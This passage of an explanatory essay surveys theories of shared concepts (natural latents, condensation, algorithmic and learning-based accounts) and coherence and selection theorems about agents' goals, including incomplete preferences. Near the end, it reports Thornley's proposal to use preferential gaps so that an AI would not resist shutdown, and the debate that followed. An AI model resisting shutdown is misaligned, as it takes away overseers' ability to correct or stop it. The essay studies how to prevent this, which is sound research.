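A rough check gives nearly the same number. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the doubt is then about 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

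The theorem's bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median, out of the 1 bit it contains. Because the median is a yes-or-no variable, the best guess from the bias is wrong at most 6% of the time. The bound is loose because it counts the redundancy error twice, although only the second batch has one. Adding up each batch's own error gives 0.058 bits. The paper leaves this refinement as an exercise.

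### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables X₁ and X₂ always satisfy a deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given that shared value. Redundancy requires the constraint, which is the same kind that appeared in the Telephone theorem, and mediation requires the independence.

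We can picture this as a table with a row for every possible first ticket and a column for every possible second ticket. If we sort the rows and columns by date, all the probability falls in separate blocks along the diagonal, one for each date. Within a block, knowing the row gives no information about the column. The natural latent is the block's label, the date.

If the machine might misprint any date as any other, however rarely, every cell of the table has nonzero probability and the blocks merge into one. The only constraint left always has the same value, and the tickets are not independent given that. So there is no longer an exact natural latent, although the date is still obviously the right answer.

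The paper's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. The observables are the detailed states of separate chunks of gas, each small compared with the container but still holding a huge number of molecules. Each chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the estimates agree almost perfectly, so there is an approximate constraint between the chunks. Chaos scrambles everything else, so chunks that are not too close together are approximately independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect the natural latent between them to be approximately the temperature, or something isomorphic to it.

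The same pattern can appear over time. Suppose that after many steps of a Markov chain, one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same while the rest has thoroughly mixed. The conserved component is then an approximate natural latent between the early state and the late one. In the two-bit game of Telephone, the conserved component is the bit that every player copies exactly.

How one groups the observables affects the error, because the error bound grows with the number of observables. For 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, it is much better to treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other than to treat each roll as an observable and require only that the other 999 reveal the bias.

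### Latents with some noise in them

The bias of Carol's coin is not strictly redundant, because no finite number of tosses will reveal it exactly. The 2023 version of the theory handled such cases with a looser condition, which required only that, given one observable, the other adds almost nothing about the latent. In symbols, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) must be small, but H(Λ | X₁) need not be. A latent that satisfies this condition and mediation is a *stochastic* natural latent. One that also satisfies the stricter condition is *deterministic*.

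The simplest stochastic natural latent is a deterministic one with noise attached, such as the date plus the result of a hidden coin toss. The tickets contain no information about the toss, so once one ticket is known, the other still adds nothing about the latent. But Bob's concepts may not reveal the toss either, which weakens the guarantee of translation. Bob's latent will give Alice all the information about the observables that hers contains, but it may not give her the value of her latent. Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents throughout an earlier paper, and later complained that this had put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in it.

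However, stochastic latents are easier to find in data. Researchers can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. If every approximate stochastic latent came with an approximate deterministic one, they could search for stochastic latents and still get the strong guarantee that deterministic latents provide.

In the exact case it does, because the label of the block in the table is always available. The approximate case turned out to be very hard. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and that August they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a step that failed, and nobody could repair it.

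In a comment on that post, a reader gave an everyday example of what the theorem would mean. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose that temperature explains the whole connection between the two, and that once you had observed either one, you would learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the other. The exact temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, although neither sign reveals it. The deterministic latent would be roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures as the fog.

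In August 2026, Lorell posted a new proof that he had spent about a month getting language models to write in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many possible values. If some latent has small stochastic errors, there is a function of the observables whose deterministic errors add up to at most a constant times the sum of the stochastic errors. A machine-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement, but another researcher had independently written the same conjecture in Lean, and the proof carried over to his version.

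The constant was 1,771. Others have since reduced it to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that the true value is around 2. The difference matters a lot in practice. Once Carol has seen one batch of tosses, a second batch of the same size tells her about half a bit more about the bias, however long the batches are. The stochastic errors therefore total about 1 bit, and the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 96 bits. But two batches of 1,000 tosses share only about 4 bits, so even a latent with no information would have smaller errors than that. The same problem arises with the temperature of a gas, because a second chunk of gas always makes the estimate slightly more precise. A constant near 2 would make the guarantee informative for such cases if the observables share many bits. With a constant of 96, it is informative only where the stochastic errors total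 less than about 1/96 of the information the observables share, as they might for a date with very rare misprints.

### Do the two minds predict the same things?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the two observables. A person and an AI will not agree on everything, but the theorems allow them to disagree about the rest of the world. The paper also allows mediation and redundancy to hold only approximately, but it does not extend this tolerance to the agreement about the observables.

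An objection from 2024 is that natural latents are fragile when each agent mixes a tiny probability of some other hypothesis into its predictions. Suppose a million random bits, X₁, go into a telephone line, and X₂ comes out. Alice is almost sure that the line works, so that X₁ and X₂ are identical, while Bob is almost sure that it is dead and puts out unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

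For Alice, the whole million-bit message is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two ends of the line are independent to within about a billionth of a bit, so an empty latent is natural. Their latents differ in size by a million bits even though the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction.

Alice and Bob disagree flatly about whether the line works, so a failure to translate is no surprise. But the example still rules out the rule we would like to have, in which a small disagreement causes at most a proportionately small failure of translation. Longer messages make the mismatch as large as we like compared with the disagreement. This happens because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. Bob's predictions are a billionth of a bit from those of a completely dead line, and Alice's are 50 bits from Bob's,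 but Alice's are almost a million bits from those of a dead line.

Much of the loss occurs because Bob's empty latent ignores the tiny chance that the line works. Suppose he kept a latent that recorded whether the line works and, if so, what the message was. That latent would mediate exactly under his own predictions. By a lemma in the appendix to Wentworth and Lorell, if a condition such as mediation holds exactly under one distribution, it holds under another to within the divergence between the two. Combined with the first theorem, this means Alice could recover her million-bit message from Bob's latent with at most about 50 bits missing. So the guarantee can hold despite some disagreement, provided Bob hasn't discarded possibilities he considers negligible. Real minds discard such possibilities all the time, and I don't see how they could avoid it.

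### Do they divide the world into the same parts?

Alice and Bob must also agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of some point. If both sides are equally likely, the redundancy error for the side is zero when X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, but one bit when they are the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, although nothing about the particles has changed.

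Wentworth replies that physics is local, and adds that redescribing each part *separately* is harmless. Measuring one position in inches and the other in centimetres doesn't change the information in each part, so every natural latent survives. Only descriptions that mix the parts are a problem, and he points out that an evolving creature's senses don't blend five distant patches of the world together. One of the reviewers replied that many small local redescriptions, applied one after another to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to one that mixes distant parts. Locality seems a good enough answer for two creatures with eyes and hands looking at the same gear, but it is a weaker one for a system whose inputs are not laid out in space.

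Even if both agents divide the world by location, they still have to choose the size of the pieces. No single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. Wentworth agrees that requiring every part to reveal the latent is too strict for most everyday concepts. Requiring only that the latent can still be inferred without any one part is too lax, since we can remove many atoms and still recognise the dog.

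He would like a condition in between, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. This version fails because a secret can be encoded so that any 2% of the pieces reveal all of it while a single piece reveals nothing. Such a code would meet the condition without having the structure he wants. The code needs pieces that each hold an enormous amount of information, so he hopes a limit on their size would exclude it.

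### Do their concepts explain everything the parts share?

Mediation is a demanding condition too. Suppose the observables are individual people and the latent is meant to be the concept "human". Children resemble one another in ways that adults don't, and members of one family resemble one another even more. For individuals to be independent given the latent, it would have to include all of these subgroups, which is far more than most people mean by "human".

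For such concepts, Wentworth and Lorell use large random groups as the observables. Two groups of several thousand dogs will have almost the same general statistics, and a three-legged dog in one of them makes little difference. But those statistics include the typical dog genome, which takes up more than a gigabyte and which nobody has memorised. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people organise their thinking around a latent whose value they mostly don't know, and they regard why people do this as an open research question.

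Under the first theorem, each bit of shared information that Bob's latent doesn't capture can add a bit to Alice's uncertainty about hers. This may be tolerable for a concept that carries many bits, but for a one-bit concept such as Carol's median, a single uncaptured bit makes the guarantee worthless.

### Can anyone compute the translation?

Chan, Lang and Jenner's worry that information theory ignores how much computation unscrambling takes applies to natural latents too. Their example is a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling f that is easy to apply but, as far as cryptographers know, infeasible to undo. Suppose Alice's natural latent is Λ and Bob's is f(Λ). Each observable reveals Λ and therefore f(Λ), so Bob's latent is redundant. Fixing f(Λ) also fixes Λ, so Bob's latent mediates too. Both latents are natural and perfectly isomorphic, but Alice could not compute hers from his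 in any reasonable amount of time.

The problem is less severe for some concepts. If Λ is a date, Alice can scramble every date in the century and see which result matches Bob's. This search is infeasible only if Λ has an astronomical number of possible values. Redundancy also helps, because Alice may be able to work out Λ from either observable without translating anything. But she needs a translation most when Bob has seen something she hasn't, or when he is making plans about future events.

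Wentworth fully accepted this criticism in 2023 and said that the encoding of abstractions had been his main topic for the previous month. The 2025 theorems still deal only with information. Wentworth and Lorell describe translation as possible "in principle" and add that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

Ignoring limits on computation also causes a problem in the gas example. If the container was once warm at one end and cold at the other, the detailed motion of the molecules still holds traces of that history, because the underlying physics loses no information. An observer with unlimited computing power could find connections between distant chunks that the temperature does not explain, so the temperature would not mediate between them for that observer. The chunks are independent given the temperature only for observers who can't follow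 the molecules, as is true of every physicist and presumably every AI. Under a theory that accounted for limited computing power, temperature would therefore be a more secure example of a natural latent, but Alice's and Bob's scrambled latents would no longer count as the same concept.

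## Other formal accounts of shared concepts

Suppose three people share a red, a green and a blue coin. Each coin is bent and is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of landing heads. Ana tosses the red and green coins a thousand times each and writes the results on a sheet. Ben does the same with the green and blue coins, and Chloe with the blue and red. A thousand tosses are enough to tell which way a coin is biased, so each sheet shows the biases of two coins.

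There is no natural latent over the three sheets. A latent that makes all of them independent has to include all three biases, but Ana's sheet contains nothing about the blue coin. Each pair of sheets does have a natural latent, such as the green coin's bias for Ana's and Ben's. But somebody has to choose the pairs, and the theory doesn't describe how the separate latents relate to each other. Under the weaker condition that a latent must still be recoverable when any one sheet is removed, the three biases qualify, but only together as a single latent.

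### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with all the observables at once. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the analogy of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a fixed list, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the system is judged only by how much text is fetched, with less being better.

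In the probabilistic version, the questions are the observables and the notebooks are latents. The latents tagged with an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. For a set A of observables, the *conditioned score* is

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_B | the latents above Λ_B)

The sum runs over every latent Λ_B whose set of tags B overlaps A. The latents "above" Λ_B are those with all of its tags and at least one more. A clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always has the more general ones too, so the specialised one needn't repeat their contents. In Demski's example, a notebook on fluid mechanics can rely on the one on differential equations.

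The score is at least H(X_A), the entropy of the observables asked about, because the notebooks have to reproduce them. An arrangement that reaches this minimum for every A is a *perfect condensation*.

Each of the three sheets holds about 940 bits, of which 2 encode the biases and 938 encode the exact order of heads and tails. The table shows how many bits each of three arrangements requires.

| Arrangement | Ana's sheet | Ana's and Ben's | All three |
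|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook per sheet | 940 | 1,880 | 2,820 |
| One notebook for all three biases, and one per sheet for the rest | 941 | 1,879 | 2,817 |
| One notebook per coin's bias, and one per sheet for the rest | 940 | 1,879 | 2,817 |
| *Lowest possible* | 940 | 1,879 | 2,817 |

The first arrangement stores each bias twice, so anyone who asks about Ana and Ben reads about the green coin twice. With the second, anyone who asks only about Ana has to read about the blue coin. The third is perfect apart from a negligible error, so under condensation the shared concepts are the three separate biases. Ordinary compression could make the whole record just as short, but a reader would usually have to unpack all of it to look up one sheet. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) uses "local relevance" to mean that typical questions need only a small part of the store.

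### Why two good arrangements match

Suppose Dora and Eli each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. Eisenstat proved that, for any group of these observables, Dora's latents tagged with at least the whole group determine Eli's latents tagged the same way, and vice versa.

The proof for the green coin reuses the main step from the theory of natural latents, that a mediator determines anything redundant. In a perfect condensation, each observable determines every latent tagged with it, so Ana's sheet determines Dora's notebook on the green coin. Eli's notebooks tagged "Ana" reproduce that sheet, so they also determine Dora's notebook. By the same reasoning, so do Eli's notebooks tagged "Ben". In a perfect condensation, these two collections are independent given the notebooks they share, which are the ones Eli tagged with both names. Those shared notebooks must therefore determine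 what Dora wrote.

The theorem matches stacks of notebooks rather than individual notebooks. Suppose every sheet also carries the date, which goes in a notebook with all three tags. Dora could write the green coin's bias in a code that she reverses on odd days. This requires nothing extra, because the date notebook is always available, but her green notebook can't be read on its own. Only her date and green notebooks together match Eli's.

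Condensation also handles the date better than natural latents do. The date can be worked out from every sheet, but it isn't a natural latent over the three sheets because it doesn't account for the coins they share. The natural latent between Ana's and Ben's sheets is the date and the green bias combined, whereas condensation puts the date in its own notebook.

This is some progress on subclaim 1b, that the shared abstractions are discrete. However, condensation separates concepts only by which observables they contribute to. A gear's speed and temperature would share a notebook, and describing the gear by those two quantities would score no better than describing it by two blends of them.

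The theories agree when a natural latent exists. Putting the latent in a notebook with every tag, and each observable's remaining detail in its own notebook, gives a condensation with about twice the error. Conversely, if all the information shared within a group of observables is shared by every member, the notebooks tagged with the whole group form a natural latent.

### Where condensation runs into trouble

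A perfect condensation requires a single observable to reveal each latent, which is seldom realistic. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) relaxes this to *almost perfect* condensation, in which a latent need only be recoverable from enough of the observables it contributes to. His example is a collection of dice with random biases, where each observation is the sum of a roll of two of the dice. One sum reveals little about either die, but each die contributes to many sums, which together can reveal its bias.

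If the latents in both arrangements contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables, they should correspond one to one. Without that condition, each latent in one arrangement is still determined by a small set of latents in the other. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without full statements or proofs, and would like examples that are less artificial than the dice.

He also considers a random walk, in which someone steps left or right at random every second. One observer might remember the walker's position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another might do the same but divide the time at different points. Both arrangements are sensible. The two observers' variables don't match one to one, but each of the second observer's can be nearly determined from a few of the first's. If everyday concepts are like this, two minds could have different concepts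 and still translate between them.

Some sets of observables have no good condensation at all. Take two fair coins and a lamp that lights when they match. Any two of these three are independent, so a perfect score for every pair would require that no notebook with two tags contain any information. The notebooks would then hold 3 bits in total, but the coins and the lamp together contain only 2. (There is no natural latent over these three either.)

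Another of Demski's reservations is that condensation ignores how much thinking the clerks have to do. A notebook in an unbreakable cipher counts the same as one in plain English, so condensation still has the problem of the one-way permutation. He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks hard to justify except by its results. If the clerks could follow any instructions about what to fetch, they would retrieve the least if the answer to each possible enquiry were compressed separately, with no shared concepts. Counting storage as well as retrieval might bring the shared concepts back, but that theory doesn't exist yet.

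The theory gives a way to score arrangements but not a method for finding them. Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) takes candidate arrangements from the internal activity of small language models. One source is a sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder's features got 86% of the way to the best score, well ahead of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. But PCA scored higher when the concept was which of 50 words began a prompt, because the autoencoder used up its features on individual words.

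The results depended heavily on the choice of observables. Kirchner used word positions, and on random stretches of web text no method found shared concepts worth storing. He stresses that he did not test Eisenstat's theorem, which would require checking whether two high-scoring arrangements contain the same concepts.

### Shortest programs instead of probabilities

Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, lists an algorithmic theory of abstractions as one of its research directions in *Convergence of abstractions*. Such a theory replaces entropy with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. It can therefore be applied to a single dataset without a probability distribution over possible datasets.

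*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* restates natural latents in these terms. A string Λ is natural over some data if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: Λ plus a separate string for each data point is close to the shortest description of all the data.
- Redundancy: for each data point, Λ plus a separate string is close to the shortest description of that point alone.

For any two strings that meet both conditions, a short program can compute each from the other. The error grows only with the logarithm of the lengths involved.

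The title refers to a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those", and a bartender who understands which kind he means. According to the post, this works because both sort the drinks into groups, with a natural latent within each group and independence between groups. If such a grouping exists, it is unique. They must already agree on what counts as one drink and share a programming language and background knowledge.

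This method would not find the coins. Every pair of sheets is related, so all three belong in one group, and that group has no natural latent. Even for two sheets, the allowed error is too large. The logarithm of a sheet's length is about 11 bits, so the theorem can't detect a concept only 1 bit long. The theorem is better suited to concepts with long descriptions, such as whatever all dogs have in common.

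Condensation also has an algorithmic version, in which the notebooks contain strings. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* tries a simple form of it on a sequence of bits of which 70% are ones. A thousand such bits compress to about 881, but storing each bit in its own string takes at least 1,000. The best arrangement therefore either ignores the 70% frequency, which is the intended concept, or lumps the bits into groups. Gillen credits Eisenstat with a possible remedy, in which the top string specifies a probability distribution over the other strings, and each of those counts as longer the less probable it is.

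### Levels that run on their own

Fernando Rosas, who studies complex systems, starts from how a system changes over time. He asks when a higher level of description is self-contained, in the way that a programmer can follow a piece of software without tracking the transistors. If X is the detailed state and Z is a summary of it, one basic requirement is

I(Z_next; X_now | Z_now) = 0

This means that someone who knows the current summary can't predict the next one any better by learning the details.

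While the coins stay the same, each bias is self-contained, because today's bias is also tomorrow's. Now suppose someone paints the red coin green every night and brings in a new red one. The green bias is no longer self-contained, because tomorrow's green coin is today's red one. The red and green biases together are still self-contained, so on this account the concept would be the pair. Natural latents and condensation, applied to a single day's sheets, would give the same answer as before.

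A self-contained concept also doesn't have to be recoverable from separate parts of the system. For example, a large board might have lamps that are each equally likely to start on or off, with exactly one lamp, chosen at random, switching every minute. The number of lit lamps alternates between odd and even, so its parity is self-contained. But working out the parity requires seeing the whole board, so it doesn't count as redundant information. Self-containment is easy to achieve, though, because both a summary that never changes and the complete detailed state have it. A theory of *shared* concepts would need some further reason for different minds to choose the same level.

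### What a mind could actually learn

The agents in these theories already know the true probabilities or the shortest programs. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argues that a theory of convergent concepts has to include what a mind can learn from limited data with limited computing power.

Limited data alone can affect which concepts someone forms. Suppose each coin landed heads either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. Identifying a coin's bias with 95% reliability would take about 700,000 tosses, so someone with a thousand tosses would have little reason to form the concept. With several million tosses on each sheet, the bias shared by each pair of sheets would again be that pair's natural latent.

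Limited computing power can prevent minds from acquiring a shared concept. Suppose two sheets contain different stretches of output from a cryptographic random-number generator with one secret seed. Each sheet is long enough to determine the seed in principle, and the seed explains everything the sheets share, so it is a natural latent. A perfect condensation would also put it in a shared notebook. But if the generator is secure, no feasible method could distinguish the sheets from unrelated coin tosses, so neither mind would ever acquire the concept. The one-way permutation, by contrast, makes it infeasible to translate between two concepts that both minds already have.

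A theory that met Kosoy's demand would specify a class of learners and prove which concepts they acquire and how much data and time they need. In the original coin example, an efficient learner could easily find all three biases, but whether it would store them separately depends on how it learns and what it has to predict.

### What would choose between them

For the original coins, the accounts largely agree that the biases are worth keeping for general use and that the exact order of heads and tails is specific to one sheet. They differ on how to divide up the biases and on harder cases such as the lamps and the secret seed.

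Researchers could choose between them by proving a theorem about learning. The theorem would show what learners store when they have limited data and computing power and must answer varied questions about the sheets. If they had to keep a separate variable for each coin, that would favour condensation. If a single code for all three biases worked just as well, condensation's finer divisions would describe a tidy way to store knowledge, but other minds would have no particular reason to use them. Researchers could also train networks of many designs on the same data and inspect them. If the networks reliably learned to track whether the number of lit lamps was odd or even, redundancy would be too strict a condition for a natural abstraction.

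## Theorems about goals: does selection favour a single utility function?

An AI could share all its makers' concepts and still want something quite different. Selection theorems are meant to narrow down what form its wants could take. The oldest candidates are the coherence theorems, which lead to a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If selection reliably produced such agents, researchers would know to look for a utility function inside a trained network or a person.

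### What coherence theorems assume

The best-known theorem is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences match those of an expected utility maximiser if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
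- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would otherwise get the same thing, Z, in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

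The theorem only connects two descriptions of an agent, so it doesn't show that breaking an axiom does any harm. People argue for that with *money pumps*. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. After three swaps she has the fruit she started with and three pennies fewer.

But she might just enjoy swapping fruit. If her utility can depend on the whole history of her trades, whatever she does will fit some utility function. A coherence theorem therefore has to specify what the agent cares about. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers only agents that care about the state of the world at some final time.

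Selection would remove her only if somebody offered her those trades and her losses mattered compared with everything else that separates her from her rivals. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) lists the usual argument's assumptions, including a measurable, exchangeable resource and actions that amount to bets of that resource. Evolution fits these assumptions awkwardly, because reproductive fitness is a label that biologists apply to organisms, not something an organism holds and can stake.

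Grace (2021) defends a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that the arguments describe a pressure on minds. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that this pressure may often be too weak to matter and applies only to things that have preferences.

### Two coherent gamblers

Coherence also leaves open *which* utility function an agent has, and that can decide whether it survives. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly stake any fraction f of her wealth on an even-money bet that she wins 60% of the time. In the long run, 60% of her bets multiply her wealth by 1 + f and 40% multiply it by 1 − f, so its growth rate per bet is

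g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2 and growth of about 2% a bet. Choosing the stake this way is called the Kelly criterion. Her *average* wealth across all possible outcomes grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2f a bet, which is highest when she stakes everything.

| Stake | Average wealth after 100 bets, from $1 | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
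| 10% | $7 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $51 | $7.50 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $83 million | $0 |

The $83 million comes entirely from one chance in about 15 billion trillion of winning every bet. Staking everything is still coherent for a gambler whose utility is her wealth, just as staking 20% is for one whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Neither can lose to a money pump, but only the second gambler still has money in the long run. Wentworth counts the Kelly criterion as a selection theorem, and unlike the coherence theorems it is directly about which agents last. *Understanding Selection Theorems* describes the agents that win as maximising expected utility with respect to the selected resource, which, as the table shows, need not mean maximising the expected amount of that resource.

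Which goal selection favours depends on how long selection runs and whether losses are shared. Of a million independent gamblers who start with $1 and stake everything on each bet, about 6,000 remain after ten bets. They hold $1,024 each, and their total is about four times what a million gamblers who staked 20% each time would have. A selection process that rewarded total wealth after ten bets would therefore favour the goal that leads gamblers to stake everything, although after thirty bets there would probably be none left. If the million gamblers pooled their money and divided it equally after every bet, their fund would grow by about 20% a bet, and staking everything would be the best policy.

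The gamblers' plans for the money hardly affect how well they do. One who plans to build a temple and one who plans to fund an opera will do equally well if both stake 20% and neither spends anything yet. But spending 3% of one's wealth after each bet would turn the growth of 2% into a decline of about 1%. Selection here favours a particular attitude to risk and some patience, but it barely constrains the final goal.

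### A committee whose members hold vetoes

Both gamblers can compare any two options, but real agents often can't. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who prefers neither might be indifferent, in which case adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

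Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. These gaps can't be ties, because if A tied with B, and B with A−, then A would tie with A−, but she prefers A.

In 2019 Wentworth argued that such an agent behaves like a committee of utility maximisers, or *subagents*, each with a veto. Two subagents are enough in this case.

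| | Collector's utility | Archivist's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A (egg and a dollar) | 3 | 1 |
| A− (egg) | 2 | 0 |
| B (album) | 0 | 3 |

The committee trades only when neither member loses by it, so it will swap A− for A. The collector vetoes any swap of the egg for the album, and the archivist vetoes the reverse. A trader trying to move the committee from A to B and then from B to A− therefore fails at the first step. The committee can't be money-pumped, even though it has no utility function over the three options.

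A committee like this exists for any finite set of options, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and contain no cycles. The committee can have one member for each complete ranking consistent with those preferences. All the members then share every preference the agent has. Where the agent has no preference between two options, some members rank one higher and some the other, so at least one member objects to a switch in either direction.

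Whether the committee ends up with A or B depends on which it already had. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. The distribution of wealth among the traders is part of the market's internal state and affects what the market as a whole will buy. Markets are very hard to exploit, but in general no single utility function describes them. For agents with internal state, *Selection Theorems* therefore gives a different form of goal, *Pareto optimality* over several utility functions. A strategy is Pareto optimal if no other strategy would help one member without hurting another.

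Wentworth proved his result only for choices without uncertainty, and conjectured a version with probabilities. Statisticians already had a result close to that conjecture. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, and shows that the agent's preferences are then represented by a set of expected utilities rather than a single one. Nau's result does not cover preferences that depend on the agent's past.

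### Is there a theorem against such agents?

Thornley made a more sweeping objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). A strategy is *dominated* if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them establishes this.

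Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor the similar one by the statistician Leonard Savage refers to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking dominated strategies with expected utility. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some distribution that assigns nonzero probability to every circumstance. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

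The remaining arguments are money pumps. In the one for completeness, the agent can either keep A or move on to a second choice, between A− and B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may move on. It doesn't prefer B to A− either, so it may then take A−, even though it prefers A and could have kept it. But its preferences never force it to do this. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent then can't take A−, so it takes B.

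If the agent can foresee the choices ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes it act against its preferences. Suppose it did. Then the agent has turned down A, the policy bars some option X because X is worse than A, and the only option left, Y, is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A, so every option at the second choice was worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

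One commenter replied with a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap between possible worlds, and no round trip costs it money. If it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out circular preferences. Having a price for every swap also presupposes completeness, as the commenter had acknowledged. The two eventually agreed that no theorem derives expected utility from the absence of dominated strategies *alone*. The commenter still thought it odd to demand this of a coherence theorem, and denied that the doubt about completeness was new.

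People outside AI safety have long doubted that rationality requires complete preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts that Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann both argued against this requirement.

The remedy matters less for a simple agent that can't remember or foresee trades. If it loses resources, Thornley would attribute the loss to its ignorance rather than its preferences, but selection would penalise the loss either way. The committee's vetoes protect the agent without foresight, but they also make it turn down trades that would have led to better outcomes.

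### Would the committee make a deal?

Thornley proposed using preferential gaps to keep AIs from resisting shutdown. If an AI were indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one, any small advantage in running longer would give it a reason to resist. With a preferential gap between the two, small advantages would make no difference. This proposal prompted Wentworth and Lorell to write up an objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). By then, Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had persuaded Wentworth that his own 2019 argument was wrong.

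Their example is two people choosing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy more than both and the other likes it less than both, so anchovy corresponds to the album. The same argument applies to the collector and the archivist. Suppose they are equally likely to start with A− or B. A trader will offer B if they hold A−, and will then offer A if they hold B. Left to themselves, they veto both trades.

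They could sign a contract before they learn what they hold. The collector promises not to block the move from A− to B, and the archivist promises not to block the move from B to A if a coin lands heads.

| Final holding | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% |
| A− | 50% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% |

The album is as likely as before, but A has replaced A−. The collector's average utility rises from 1 to 1.5, and the archivist's from 1.5 to 2. The contract also gives the committee a utility function. If the coin lands heads, the committee ranks A above B and B above A−. If it lands tails, the committee ranks A and B equally, and both above A−.

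Wentworth and Lorell claim that some such contract is available whenever the committee prefers one option to another but can't compare a third with either of them. Committees would therefore tend to bargain their way to a single utility function. They offer this as an intuitive argument and list its weak points. The argument assumes that members consider only the current trade when they vote, but think far ahead when they sign a contract. Members must also have similar beliefs about what the trader will offer and agree on which contract to sign. The argument implies that if a market has no single utility function, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts. Most economists think real markets have no single utility function, which suggests to me that such contracts are often expensive or difficult to arrange.

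The committee's loss also comes partly from the way it votes. If an agent with the same preference gaps planned ahead, it would see that it could get from A− to A by way of B without going against its preferences at either step. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) generalises this into a rule that the agent considers whole plans and never picks one that is strictly worse than another available plan. Petersen proved that an agent following a precise version of the rule avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty. In the example, the agent always gets rid of A− without forming a preference between A and B.

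He also considered whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which he calls *trammelling*. If no unforeseen options turn up, the rule never forces a choice between options the agent can't compare. If some do, it sometimes will. But when the options fall into separate groups and the agent can compare them only within a group, it can still choose the best option from any group, which in the example means A or B.

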